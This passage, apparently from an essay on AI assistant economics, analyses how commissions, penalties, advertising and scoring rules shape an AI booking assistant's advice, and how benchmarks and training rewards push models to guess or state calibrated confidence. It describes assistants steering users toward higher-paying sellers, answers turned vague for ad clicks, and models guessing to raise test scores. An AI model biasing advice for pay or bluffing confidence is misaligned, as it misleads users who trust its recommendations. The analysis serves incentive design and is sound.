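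That is enough while the hotels pay nothing, but a commission gap of 7 would outweigh it. A subscription doesn't rule out commissions either. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a way to buy goods inside the chat, for both paying subscribers and free users, and merchants paid a fee on each completed purchase, according to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025). Subscriptions also do little about faults that users can't see. For example, six in ten guests at B have a good stay and never learn that A was the better bet.

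A flat fee per request rewards the operator for handling many requests cheaply but pays nothing extra for reading the reviews. As Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen note in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), language model providers usually charge by subscription or per token. A per-token fee has the further drawback of paying more for a long answer than for a short one that helps just as much.

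If hotels A and B pay the same commission, say 5 per booking, the operator no longer has a reason to prefer B to A. But it is still paid only when the user books, so it has a reason to recommend either hotel over a third that pays nothing, or over staying at home. An equal percentage commission also pays the operator more for more expensive products. OpenAI charged 4% on Instant Checkout sales by merchants on the shopping platform Shopify, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout*. At that rate, OpenAI would earn $3.20 on an $80 pair of shoes and $8 on a $200 pair.

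Unequal commissions reward the operator for finding the seller that pays most. A high commission is not a reliable sign of quality when the seller does well out of customers who come only once, as many hotels in tourist towns do. The case for unequal commissions may be stronger for businesses like neighbourhood restaurants, where satisfied customers return, so a better restaurant earns more from each new customer and can afford to pay a higher commission.

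### A charge for bad outcomes

If the commissions can't be changed, a designer can make the operator pay a charge *F* for each bad stay. The operator then expects to earn

*5 − 0.2F from hotel A and 12 − 0.4F from hotel B.*

It prefers A only if 0.2*F* is greater than 7, so *F* must exceed 7 / 0.2 = 35. In general,

*the charge must exceed the commission gap divided by the quality gap,*

where the quality gap is the difference between the two chances of a bad outcome. At a charge of exactly 35, the operator earns −2 from either hotel, so nobody would run the service without a fixed fee of at least 2 per booking on top. With equal commissions the gap in the numerator is zero, and any positive charge is enough.

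Under this rule, the charge must be large when the options are close in quality. If the chance of a good stay at B were 0.75, the quality gap would be 0.05 and the charge would have to exceed 140, which is more than a good stay is worth. Insisting on that would hardly be sensible. With a charge of 100, which is what the user loses when a stay goes wrong, the operator steers only where the quality gap is below 0.07. In those cases, the user loses less than the 7 that the operator gains.

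The minimum charge rises when users underreport bad stays and when the operator must spend effort to find the better hotel. If users report only one bad stay in five, the operator expects to pay a fifth of the charge for each bad stay, so the minimum rises from 35 to 175. To see the effect of effort, suppose the two hotels look alike until the operator has read the reviews, which costs 1 per user. A random choice leads to a bad stay 30% of the time and an informed one 20% of the time, so reading saves the operator 0.1*F* per user. Even with equal commissions, the charge must then be at least 10 for reading the reviews to be worthwhile.

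Who receives the money also affects what guests report. If the charge goes to the guest, even a guest who slept well has a reason to complain. If it goes to a regulator or a common fund, the guest has little reason to report anything. Penalties that follow an audit avoid both problems because they rely on someone other than the guest.

### Operators that cannot lose money

Charging the operator 35 on a booking that brought in 5 assumes that it will pay out more than it received. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies pay for work the payer can't observe, usually assumes *limited liability*, which means that payments to the agent can't be negative. Dütting and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to the unequal positions of the two parties, and add that it rules out solutions that work only in theory.

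The most a designer can then do with the commissions is take them back after a bad stay. Instant Checkout had a similar rule. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI refunded the merchant's fee if the customer returned the product. With the two hotels, the operator would keep 5 in 80% of bookings at A and 12 in 60% of bookings at B, which averages 4 and 7.2 per booking. The refund cuts the gain from steering users to B from 7 to 3.2 per booking, but B still pays the operator more.

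To reverse the order without negative payments, somebody must add a bonus for good stays. If the operator loses its commission after a bad stay and receives a bonus *S* after a good one, it earns 0.8 × (5 + *S*) from A and 0.6 × (12 + *S*) from B. Both equal 16.8 when *S* = 16, so the bonus must exceed 16. With unlimited liability, a fixed fee of 2 and a charge of 35 would have reduced the operator's expected income to zero. The difference is the cost of dealing with a firm that can't or won't bear losses, and in this example it takes up most of the 20 that the user gains from honest advice. Equalising the commissions costs far less, if the hotels can be made to agree.

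### A share of the user's gain

Instead of punishing bad outcomes, the user could give the operator a fixed share of the benefit. With no commissions, a 10% share earns the operator 8 from A and 6 from B. An informed choice raises the expected benefit from 70 to 80, so this share just covers the cost of 1 for reading the reviews. If the hotels keep paying commissions of 5 and 12, the share must exceed 7 / 20 = 35% for the operator to earn more from A.

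| How the operator earns money | From A | From B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription or flat fee | same | same | neither |
| Commission of 5 from each hotel | 5 | 5 | neither |
| Commissions of 5 and 12 | 5 | 12 | B |
| Commissions of 5 and 12, returned after a bad stay | 4 | 7.2 | B |
| Commissions of 5 and 12, charge of 40 per bad stay | −3 | −4 | A |
| Commission of 5 from each, charge of 10 per bad stay | 3 | 1 | A |
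| 10% of the user's gain, no commissions | 8 | 6 | A |

Economists call a fixed share a *linear contract*. It is rarely the best contract when the payer knows every probability and cost exactly. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three levels of effort, in which the best contract pays only for the best outcome and leaves the payer 3.5, while the best fixed share leaves 3. But small errors in the probabilities or costs can greatly change the best contract. A fixed share is more reliable when the payer knows only some of the agent's possible actions. Under a broad range of assumptions, no other contract then guarantees a better worst-case result. A designer who can't list every way of misleading a user has the same incomplete knowledge.

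The scheme's weakness is that someone has to measure the benefit, and a user who pays 10% of it has a reason to understate it. The scheme suits cases where the gain shows up in accounts, such as money saved on an energy bill or the correct answers a router obtains per dollar, but it is poorly suited to something like a holiday, whose benefit is hard to measure.

### Work that the payment doesn't measure

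A booking assistant should avoid bad stays, explain the cancellation terms, say how thin the evidence is and mention cheaper options that it can't book. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this kind of job in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their agent divides its effort between several tasks, some of which the payer can measure better than others. Tying pay more closely to a measured task draws effort away from the rest. If the payer can't measure an important task, a weak incentive or a fixed wage can work better than a strong incentive, provided that the agent does some of the work even without an incentive. Their best-known example is a teacher whose salary depends on test scores and who stops teaching whatever isn't in the test.

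An operator charged 40 for each reported bad stay can pay less by sending everyone to a bland chain hotel or by making complaints harder to file. Neither helps a user who wanted something else. This is a reason to remove the commission gap before adding a charge. When commissions are equal, a small charge is enough, and it distorts the other tasks less.

Dütting and colleagues also cite a result by Hermalin and Katz (1991) that an outcome-based payment, however large, can't induce a behaviour if some cheaper behaviour, or a mixture of cheaper ones, produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Suppose one assistant shows the user both hotels' records, another just says "book A", and both lead to a good stay 80% of the time. If the fuller answer costs more to produce, no charge or bonus that depends on the stay will induce the operator to provide it, so a designer who wants it has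 to score the answer itself.

### Why sellers pay for advice, and who gains from disclosure

Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani used several models of paid advice to study why firms pay commissions that can distort advice, and whether a ban would help. In *Misselling through Agents* (2009), a firm employs an agent to find customers and tell them whether a product suits them. The firm can't observe how hard the agent searches, so it pays by the sale. This gives the agent a reason to search, but also a reason to sell to people the product doesn't suit. Unsuitable sales lead to fines or damage the firm's reputation, but preventing all of them would require weaker sales incentives, so the firm tolerates some.

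*How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of customers. *Wary* customers know that the adviser has an interest and discount the advice, so firms gain little from bias. A commission can then be useful because it gives the adviser a reason to find out which product fits. *Naive* customers think the advice is unbiased. A naive user who is recommended hotel B would value it at 80 when it is worth 60, so B could overcharge by up to 20 and pay its commission of 12 from the proceeds. Mandatory disclosure helps here by making naive customers wary. If commissions are banned or capped, advisers may stop gathering information.

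Disclosing commissions can also do harm. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012) models two sellers competing for an adviser's recommendation. The seller with lower costs can afford the higher commission, so the adviser's bias favours the product that is cheaper to supply, which has some value for the economy as a whole. Once customers see the commissions, they value the product with the higher commission less, both sellers cut their payments, and the cheaper supplier loses some of its advantage. Total welfare may fall as a result, but that total includes the sellers' profits, and a user who wants the better hotel benefits little from another hotel's lower running costs.

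Sellers can also respond by changing what they sell. *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2026) models a single seller who offers a menu of products of different quality, knowing that an intermediary will then inform the buyer. The intermediary cares about the buyer's benefit but also favors high-quality, expensive products. When this bias is strong, the seller offers one product and the buyer gains nothing from the advice. As the bias weakens, the seller adds cheaper options to keep buyers who would otherwise buy nothing.

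Buyers are better off with a nearly unbiased intermediary than with a heavily biased one, but Kyriazis and Lou find that between these extremes, a small reduction in bias can leave buyers worse off because the seller redesigns its menu. Total surplus is also lower with the intermediary than when the seller informs buyers directly, since the seller loses more profit than buyers gain. The model doesn't predict what hotels would do, because it assumes that the intermediary's bias is a preference for quality unrelated to any commission, that the seller has no competitors, and that the intermediary commits to its rule in advance. It still undermines the assumption behind the two-hotel calculations that prices and products stay the same when the operator's pay changes.

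### Evidence from human advisers

For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar sent trained auditors, posing as customers, to life insurance agents in India. The agents earned higher commissions on whole-life policies, which combine insurance with saving. A customer could get the same cover and more savings by buying term insurance and putting the rest of the money in a bank, but agents recommended whole-life policies in 60% to 80% of visits. They also tended to agree with what the customer already believed, even when it was wrong.

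During the study, India began requiring agents to disclose their commission on one type of policy. Agents responded by recommending that type less often and switching to other high-commission products that had no disclosure requirement. A disclosure rule for AI assistants that covered hotel bookings but not travel insurance would encourage a similar shift toward travel insurance.

The United Kingdom went further and, from the end of 2012, banned advisers from taking commissions from the providers of new retail investments. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the financial regulator found that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commissions, and that product charges had fallen by at least the amount of those commissions. The share of retail investment products bought without advice rose from about 40% to about two-thirds. A 2016 government review reported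 that the share of advice firms asking clients for at least £100,000 to invest rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015.

Both the benefit and the drawback are roughly what we would expect from Inderst and Ottaviani's models. But the figures only compare the periods before and after the reform, which also raised the qualifications advisers needed, and online investment platforms were growing anyway. The change in how advisers were paid may therefore not explain all of the difference. The drawback may be smaller for AI assistants, because one more conversation costs an operator very little, whereas a human adviser can't profitably serve a client with £5,000 for a modest fee.

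Experiments on disclosure are less encouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar sent them a suggestion. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16.50 on average. When advisers earned more for high estimates, they suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive and about $24 if they did. Disclosure raised the suggestions by about $4, but the estimators discounted them by only about $2.70 more and earned less than they did without disclosure.

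Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later traced the effect to advisers who exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and to advisers who feel it is acceptable to mislead a customer who has been warned (*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, 2011). A label on the user's screen would not affect a language model in this way, since it changes neither the prompt nor the training. The customer's half of the problem, discounting biased advice too little, carries over more readily and fits the weak effect of "Sponsored" labels on book buyers. The 2011 paper also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. An operator could arrange this by showing a second answer from a model given no information about the sponsors.

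### How the main assistants earn money

The large AI companies have chosen different sources of income. Anthropic earns money from subscriptions and business contracts, and its *Claude is a space to think* commits the company to keeping its assistant Claude free of advertisements and paid product placements. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and businesses, but it sells advertising too. According to its *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements may appear below answers on the Free and Go plans, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages and features. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that its advertising business was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026.

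OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence answers, and it runs the two on separate systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the advertising system. One language model reads the conversation and proposes advertisements, filters remove unsuitable ones, an auction sets the placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction. The separation keeps sponsors' names out of the assistant's prompt.

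Even so, separate advertising gives the operator an interest in what the answer says. OpenAI introduced pay-per-click bidding in May 2026 (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026), and by August most campaigns used either that or bidding aimed at outcomes such as sales. Suppose hotel B pays 3 per click for an advertisement below the answer. Perhaps 5% of users click on the advertisement if the assistant clearly recommends hotel A, and 15% if the answer is vague. The vague answer then earns the operator an average of 0.30 more per user and costs the user 10. If the operator chooses between versions of its model by revenue, it can end up with vague answers even though no advertiser influenced them and no employee wanted them to be vague.

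Anthropic also argues that even advertisements kept separate from the answers reward a company for the time people spend in the chat, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. OpenAI states as a principle that it doesn't optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Anthropic is defending its own business model, and a subscription also rewards a company for keeping people coming back, so its claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is too strong. But a subscriber who gets a quick answer and leaves costs the company less to serve, whereas a free user who does so sees fewer advertisements.

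The advertisements themselves can still draw users away from what they asked for. The Hungarian business site Portfolio describes a few manual trials of the live product by Wu and colleagues, in which users who asked for a particular brand often saw an advertisement for a competitor. These trials were illustrations and don't establish how frequently this happens.

Shopping has separate terms. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says that product results are not advertisements and that partnerships don't influence them. OpenAI made a similar promise about the Instant Checkout fee in 2025. It didn't favour products that supported the checkout, but when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly on whether they offered the checkout, alongside factors such as price and availability, "to optimize the user experience". A one-tap purchase probably is more convenient, but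 it also paid OpenAI a fee, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (March 2026) announced that merchants would use their own checkouts instead, and the current list of ranking factors no longer includes Instant Checkout.

Google places advertisements closer to the answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries & Multiturn Ads* reports that they can appear within or alongside AI-generated responses in Google's search engine, in sections marked "Sponsored", and now also in responses to follow-up questions. Google also plans sponsored recommendations inside AI-generated answers, according to Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%*. Android Central's *Google flips the script, reportedly considers putting ads in Gemini app* (2026) reports that Google's separate Gemini app had no advertisements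 in spring 2026, though the company was considering them.

### Auctions for advertisements in generated text

An operator that puts advertisements inside answers needs a way to decide which one goes where and at what price. Some early designs let advertisers bid for influence over each word or passage as the model writes. That is slow, and it can produce advertisements that readers don't recognise. Others sell a whole answer at once, so a hotel can't bid for just the paragraph about hotels.

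Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, propose inserting advertisements into an answer without changing its wording. The model first writes its answer without advertisements. Advertisers have already submitted finished texts, which the operator can screen in advance, and have bid on broad topics such as hotels or flights. The operator estimates how well each gap between sentences fits each topic, multiplies each advertiser's bids by those estimates, and adds the results. If a gap is 80% about hotels and 20% about flights, a hotel chain that bids 10 for hotels and nothing for flights has a value of 8 for that gap. An airline that bids 2 for hotels and 12 for flights has a value of 4.

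The hotel chain wins and pays 4, the value that the airline loses because the hotel chain takes part. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which the price depends only on the other bids, so an advertiser gains nothing by misstating its own value. This is only approximately true here, because a budget airline values a business trip and a family holiday differently, but a single bid on "airlines" covers both. Xu and colleagues prove that the gain from misreporting shrinks as the topics get finer. In a simulation, an auction with 100,000 advertisers and 100 gaps took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop.

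Such an auction secures honesty between advertisers and the operator. Xu and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of the advertisers' and the platform's benefits, which leaves out the user. If hotel B values a booking more than hotel A does, the operator will learn this accurately from the auction and advertise B. The user is protected by the rule that the operator must leave the answer as written and label the advertisement. Users may want more protection. In a small survey by the same researchers in April 2025, 31 of 48 people called advertisements in AI answers unacceptable and two called them acceptable.

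### What operators must disclose

In the United States, the main rule is the general ban on deceptive practices in the Federal Trade Commission Act. A 2015 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), quoted by Xu and colleagues, treats an advertisement as deceptive if it misleads consumers into thinking it is independent or impartial. An assistant that recommended B because B paid for it, and presented this as neutral advice, would conflict with that principle. The ban doesn't require an operator to publish the size of its commissions.

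European Union law is more specific. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, requires traders that answer consumers' search queries to clearly disclose paid advertisements and payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The recitals to the amendment, which explain its purpose, count a higher commission per sale as such a payment if it leads to a higher ranking. Services that let consumers search offers from different sellers must also state the main factors that determine the ranking. The directive defines ranking as the prominence given to products, whatever the technology, so a spoken or written recommendation plausibly counts as ranking.

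Two newer EU laws add limited disclosure duties. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each advertisement and name who paid for it, but its definition of a platform, a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, fits a private chat poorly. The AI Act requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, but it contains no general duty to disclose commissions.

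None of these general rules requires the operator to state both amounts. A notice such as "we may earn a commission when you book" would be true of both hotels A and B, so the user would learn that the adviser has a financial interest but not which hotel pays it more. To correct for the bias, the user needs to know that B pays 12 and A pays 5.

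## Scoring reports when the outcome becomes known

Payments that depend on the stay may not get an operator to show its evidence, so a designer who wants the assistant's information has to score the report itself. This is easiest when the assistant states a probability and somebody later learns what happened.

Suppose an assistant reports a 0.6 chance of a good stay at hotel B. One stay can't show whether 0.6 was right, because either outcome is consistent with it. But a designer can choose a scoring rule under which the assistant maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Such a rule is called a *proper scoring rule*, and it is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score.

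The calculations below assume that the designer learns the outcome at both hotels, whichever one the user books. This assumption is reasonable for a claim about typical guests, since other people stay at both. The assumption often fails for a router, because sending a message to one unit shows whether that unit was right but not which other unit would have been right, as *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out.

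### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

The best-known rule is the *quadratic* or *Brier* loss, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a good stay counts as 1 and a bad stay as 0, the loss is the square of the difference between the report and the outcome. A report of 0.6 loses 0.16 after a good stay and 0.36 after a bad one.

To see why honesty is best, let *p* be the probability the assistant believes and *r* the one it reports. Its expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which multiplies out to *r*² − 2*pr* + *p*. Adding and subtracting *p*² gives

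*expected loss = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).*

The second term measures how uncertain the stay is, and the report can't change it. The first term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

A simpler score would use the gap itself instead of its square. The expected loss is then *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*), a straight line in *r*. If *p* is above one half, the line slopes down, so the assistant minimizes its expected loss by reporting 1. It would report 1 for both hotel A and hotel B, and the user could no longer tell them apart.

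The *logarithmic* rule sets the loss to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, because the expected loss is smallest when *p*/*r* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which means *r* = *p*. The table shows the expected losses for an assistant that assigns probability 0.6 to a good stay at B.

| Report for hotel B | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
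|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | unlimited |

The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most at extreme probabilities. The penalty for a false claim of certainty is 1 under the quadratic rule and unbounded under the logarithmic rule. An unbounded penalty may suit a designer who most wants to avoid confident errors, but later experiments show that it causes problems in training.

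### What all proper rules have in common

Leonard Savage (1971) showed that every proper rule corresponds to a convex curve, meaning one that never bends downwards, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery (2007) showed this in a more general form. We now use scores, where higher is better, instead of losses. Let *G*(*p*) be the average score of an honest assistant that believes *p*.

For any fixed report, the average score is a straight line in *p*, because it weights the score after a good stay by *p* and the score after a bad one by 1 − *p*. Under a proper rule, honesty always picks the highest of these lines, and the highest of a set of straight lines traces a convex curve. The argument also runs the other way. A designer can start from any smooth convex curve *G* and set

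*score = G(r) + G′(r) × (outcome − r),*

where *G*′(*r*) is the slope of the curve at *r*. An assistant that believes *p* but reports *r* then earns, on average, the height at *p* of the line that touches the curve at *r*. A convex curve never lies below such a line, so the honest report earns at least as much. If the curve has no straight stretches, it earns strictly more.

The quadratic rule has the curve −*p*(1 − *p*). At 0.8, the curve's height is −0.16 and its slope is 0.6, so an assistant that believes the chance is 0.6 but reports 0.8 expects a score of −0.16 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.28, which matches the table. The designer can choose where the curve bends most. If users only need to know whether the chance of a good stay exceeds 0.7, the curve can bend sharply there and stay nearly straight elsewhere.

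### What a commission does to the best report

A proper rule makes honesty best only if the report affects nothing else the operator cares about. Suppose that bookings rise with the reported probability, so that the operator earns *c* × *r* in commission, and that the quadratic loss has weight *w* in its pay. It then expects to earn

*cr − w[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)].*

Setting the slope to zero gives the best report, up to a maximum of 1:

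*r = p + c / (2w).*

For hotel B, where *c* is 12 and *p* is 0.6, the operator's best report is 0.66 at a weight of 100 and 0.80 at a weight of 30. The honest report for A is also 0.80, but at a weight of 30 the operator would inflate it to about 0.88, so a user comparing only these two hotels would still see them in the right order. That order reverses at weights below 17.5. But a third hotel with an honest report of 0.75 and no commission would already rank below B at a weight of 30.

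The formula assumes that bookings respond gradually. If the user instead books whichever hotel has the higher figure, the operator gains the full 7 by reversing the order. The operator can do this with the least added expected loss by raising B by 0.1 and lowering A by 0.1, which adds 0.02 in total. The weight must therefore exceed 7 / 0.02 = 350 to prevent the reversal. At that weight, an honest report of 0.6 followed by a bad stay costs the operator 126, more than a good stay is worth to the user.

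Rewarding accuracy enough is easier when the score is a training reward, because the operator spends no money on points and can give accuracy any weight. The operator must still value accurate reports more than the bookings it would lose because of them.

### Paying for the work of reading

A strictly proper rule can still give the operator too little reason to gather information. Suppose again that the two hotels look alike until the operator reads the reviews, at a cost of 1 per user. Without reading them, it would report 0.7 for each hotel, and its average quadratic loss would be 0.21. After reading them, it would report 0.8 and 0.6, and its average loss would be 0.20. Reading the reviews lowers the average loss by only 0.01 per report, so if the operator is paid on one report per user, the weight must be at least 100 to cover the cost.

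An assistant that always reported 0.7 would also be perfectly *calibrated*, meaning events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Its figures would be honest but wouldn't help a user choose between A and B.

Yingkai Li, Jason Hartline, Liren Shan and Yifan Wu looked for the proper scoring rule that most strongly rewards such work when the score must stay within fixed limits. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* that this rule is *V-shaped* when the assistant only decides whether to make an effort. Its convex curve has one sharp bend, at the probability the assistant would report without doing the work. For the two hotels, the rule is as follows.

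| Report | Score after a good stay | Score after a bad stay |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Exactly 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Below 0.7 | 0.29 | 1 |

Under the V-shaped rule, an operator that hasn't read the reviews expects a score of 0.50 whatever it reports. One that has read them expects 0.57 for either hotel, so reading adds about 0.07 per report, compared with 0.01 under the quadratic rule. A weight of 14 is then enough to cover the cost of reading. If payments can't be negative, the designer pays about 8 per report on average under the V-shaped rule, compared with about 80 under the quadratic rule.

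This saving leaves the designer with less detail. Every report above 0.7 earns the same, so the V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper, and the designer learns only that A is better than average and B worse. Adding a small quadratic score would give the operator a reason to report the exact figure. The designer must also know what the operator would have reported without effort, which is easier for hotels in general than for a question nobody has asked before. Lu and colleagues mention extensions to work done in several steps and to cases where the designer doesn't know what the information costs. They also apply scoring rules to prose, which must first be turned into separate claims.

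### Contracts that pay for a better decision

Sometimes the designer needs only a good choice based on the probability, not the probability itself. Clark and Reggiani (2021), in *Contracts for acquiring information*, study a payer who hires an agent to investigate and then decide. The payer sees the decision and, later, the state of the world, but not how carefully the agent investigated.

Their example is an investor with a financial adviser. A safe asset is worth 5 whatever happens. A risky one is worth 10 if prices rise and 0 if they fall, and the chance of a fall is two in three. Giving the adviser a share of the proceeds encourages research, but it also pays the adviser for a rising market that research didn't cause. The investor can subtract from the adviser's pay an amount that depends only on what the market did. Since the adviser doesn't control the market, this doesn't change which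 choice is best or how much research is worth doing.

If the adviser's share is 10%, the payer can subtract 0.5 when prices rise, because even the safe asset would have earned the adviser that much. The adviser then gets 0.5 for choosing the asset that turned out better and nothing otherwise.

The same correction works for the hotels. In the earlier scheme, a 10% share of the user's gain paid the operator an average of 8 for recommending A and 6 for recommending B. Part of that payment rewarded luck, because on some nights both hotels would have been good. Suppose the designer instead pays 10 only if the recommended hotel was good and the other would have been bad. If the outcomes of the two stays are independent, recommending A earns 10 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 3.2 on average, and recommending B earns 10 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.2. The gap is still 2, so the operator has the same incentive to read the reviews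 and pick A, at less than half the cost to the designer.

Limits on liability complicate this. Clark and Reggiani find that once payments can't go any lower, the best contract may need a further adjustment that depends on how the agent's costs of learning about different things are connected, which few designers will know. They also cite Gabriel Carroll (2016), who studies a payer who doesn't know every way the agent could investigate. The contract with the best guaranteed result is again a share of the output with a correction for the state of the world, though the payer may also want to rule out some decisions.

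### When an assistant should decline to answer

Many answers contain no probability. If a user asks whether hotel A has step-free access, the assistant can say yes, say no, or admit that it doesn't know. A designer can award 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a chosen level of confidence. An assistant that is right with probability *p* then expects

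*p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),*

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3. An assistant with a confidence of 0.8 expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer, but at 0.6 it expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should decline.

The threshold should depend on how much a wrong answer harms the user relative to how much a correct one helps. If a correct answer about access helps a wheelchair user by 10 units and a wrong one harms them by 90, the penalty should be nine times the reward, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.9. For a question about the colour of the lobby, a penalty near zero would be enough.

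### Whether tests teach models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that most tests of language models set this penalty to zero, and that this helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. A test that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else treats "I don't know" as an error, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it names a random date, and no chance if it declines.

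The first stage of training, on large amounts of text, leaves gaps in language models, particularly for facts that appear only once. Developers then compare training methods and versions by their test scores, so a version that guesses beats one that abstains when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Several of them use language models as graders, which may occasionally mark a confident wrong guess as correct.

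*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a second version of the work, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

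Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline when it isn't. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's score, so a developer would have a reason to drop it. With the penalty stated, the safeguard improved the score for all four models at every penalty from 0 to 9. (At a penalty of 0 the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

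The same experiment shows that stating the penalty isn't enough. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

One reply to the argument is that wrong answers aren't always guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can also repeat common human misconceptions, and that an automatic grader may reject a valid answer because its wording isn't on the list of accepted answers. Abstention scoring can make a model act on doubts it already has, but the penalty does nothing about a model that is 95% sure of a falsehood.

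The argument is also weak where it moves from how models are tested to how they are trained. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they did the research, and a company that trains its own models can penalise wrong answers in training whatever public leaderboards do. Its models might then look worse than a competitor's, which is presumably why Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to change. But their experiment shows only that a different score would favour a different method. Measuring how much of today's guessing comes from accuracy scoring would require training models under different scores.

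### Putting a scoring rule into the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer is correct, and the reward is

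*correctness − (q − correctness)²,*

where correctness is 1 or 0. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The RLCR reward is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers. An examiner could draw a threshold *t* at random, with low thresholds more likely than high ones (a density of 2(1 − *t*)), and count the answer only if the stated confidence *q* exceeds *t*. Averaged over the draws, a correct answer would earn 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one would lose *q*², which is exactly the RLCR reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this link in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A designer who doesn't know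 which threshold suits each user can therefore train on all of them at once and let each user apply their own.

The main experiment resembles an intermediary's work. Damani and colleagues took HotpotQA, whose questions each require information from two paragraphs, and removed none, one or both of those paragraphs from the material the model received. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open-weight model, on 20,000 such questions. To calculate the calibration error in the table, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers.

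| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lost less than one point of accuracy on HotpotQA and removed nearly all of the calibration error. Training on correctness alone made the model more overconfident on unfamiliar tests than before training, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. In a similar experiment on maths problems, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%).

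The improvement came mostly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still only 0.09 when they prompted it to skip that reasoning, and its answers were less than half as long. An operator that pays by the token may well prefer the shorter version.

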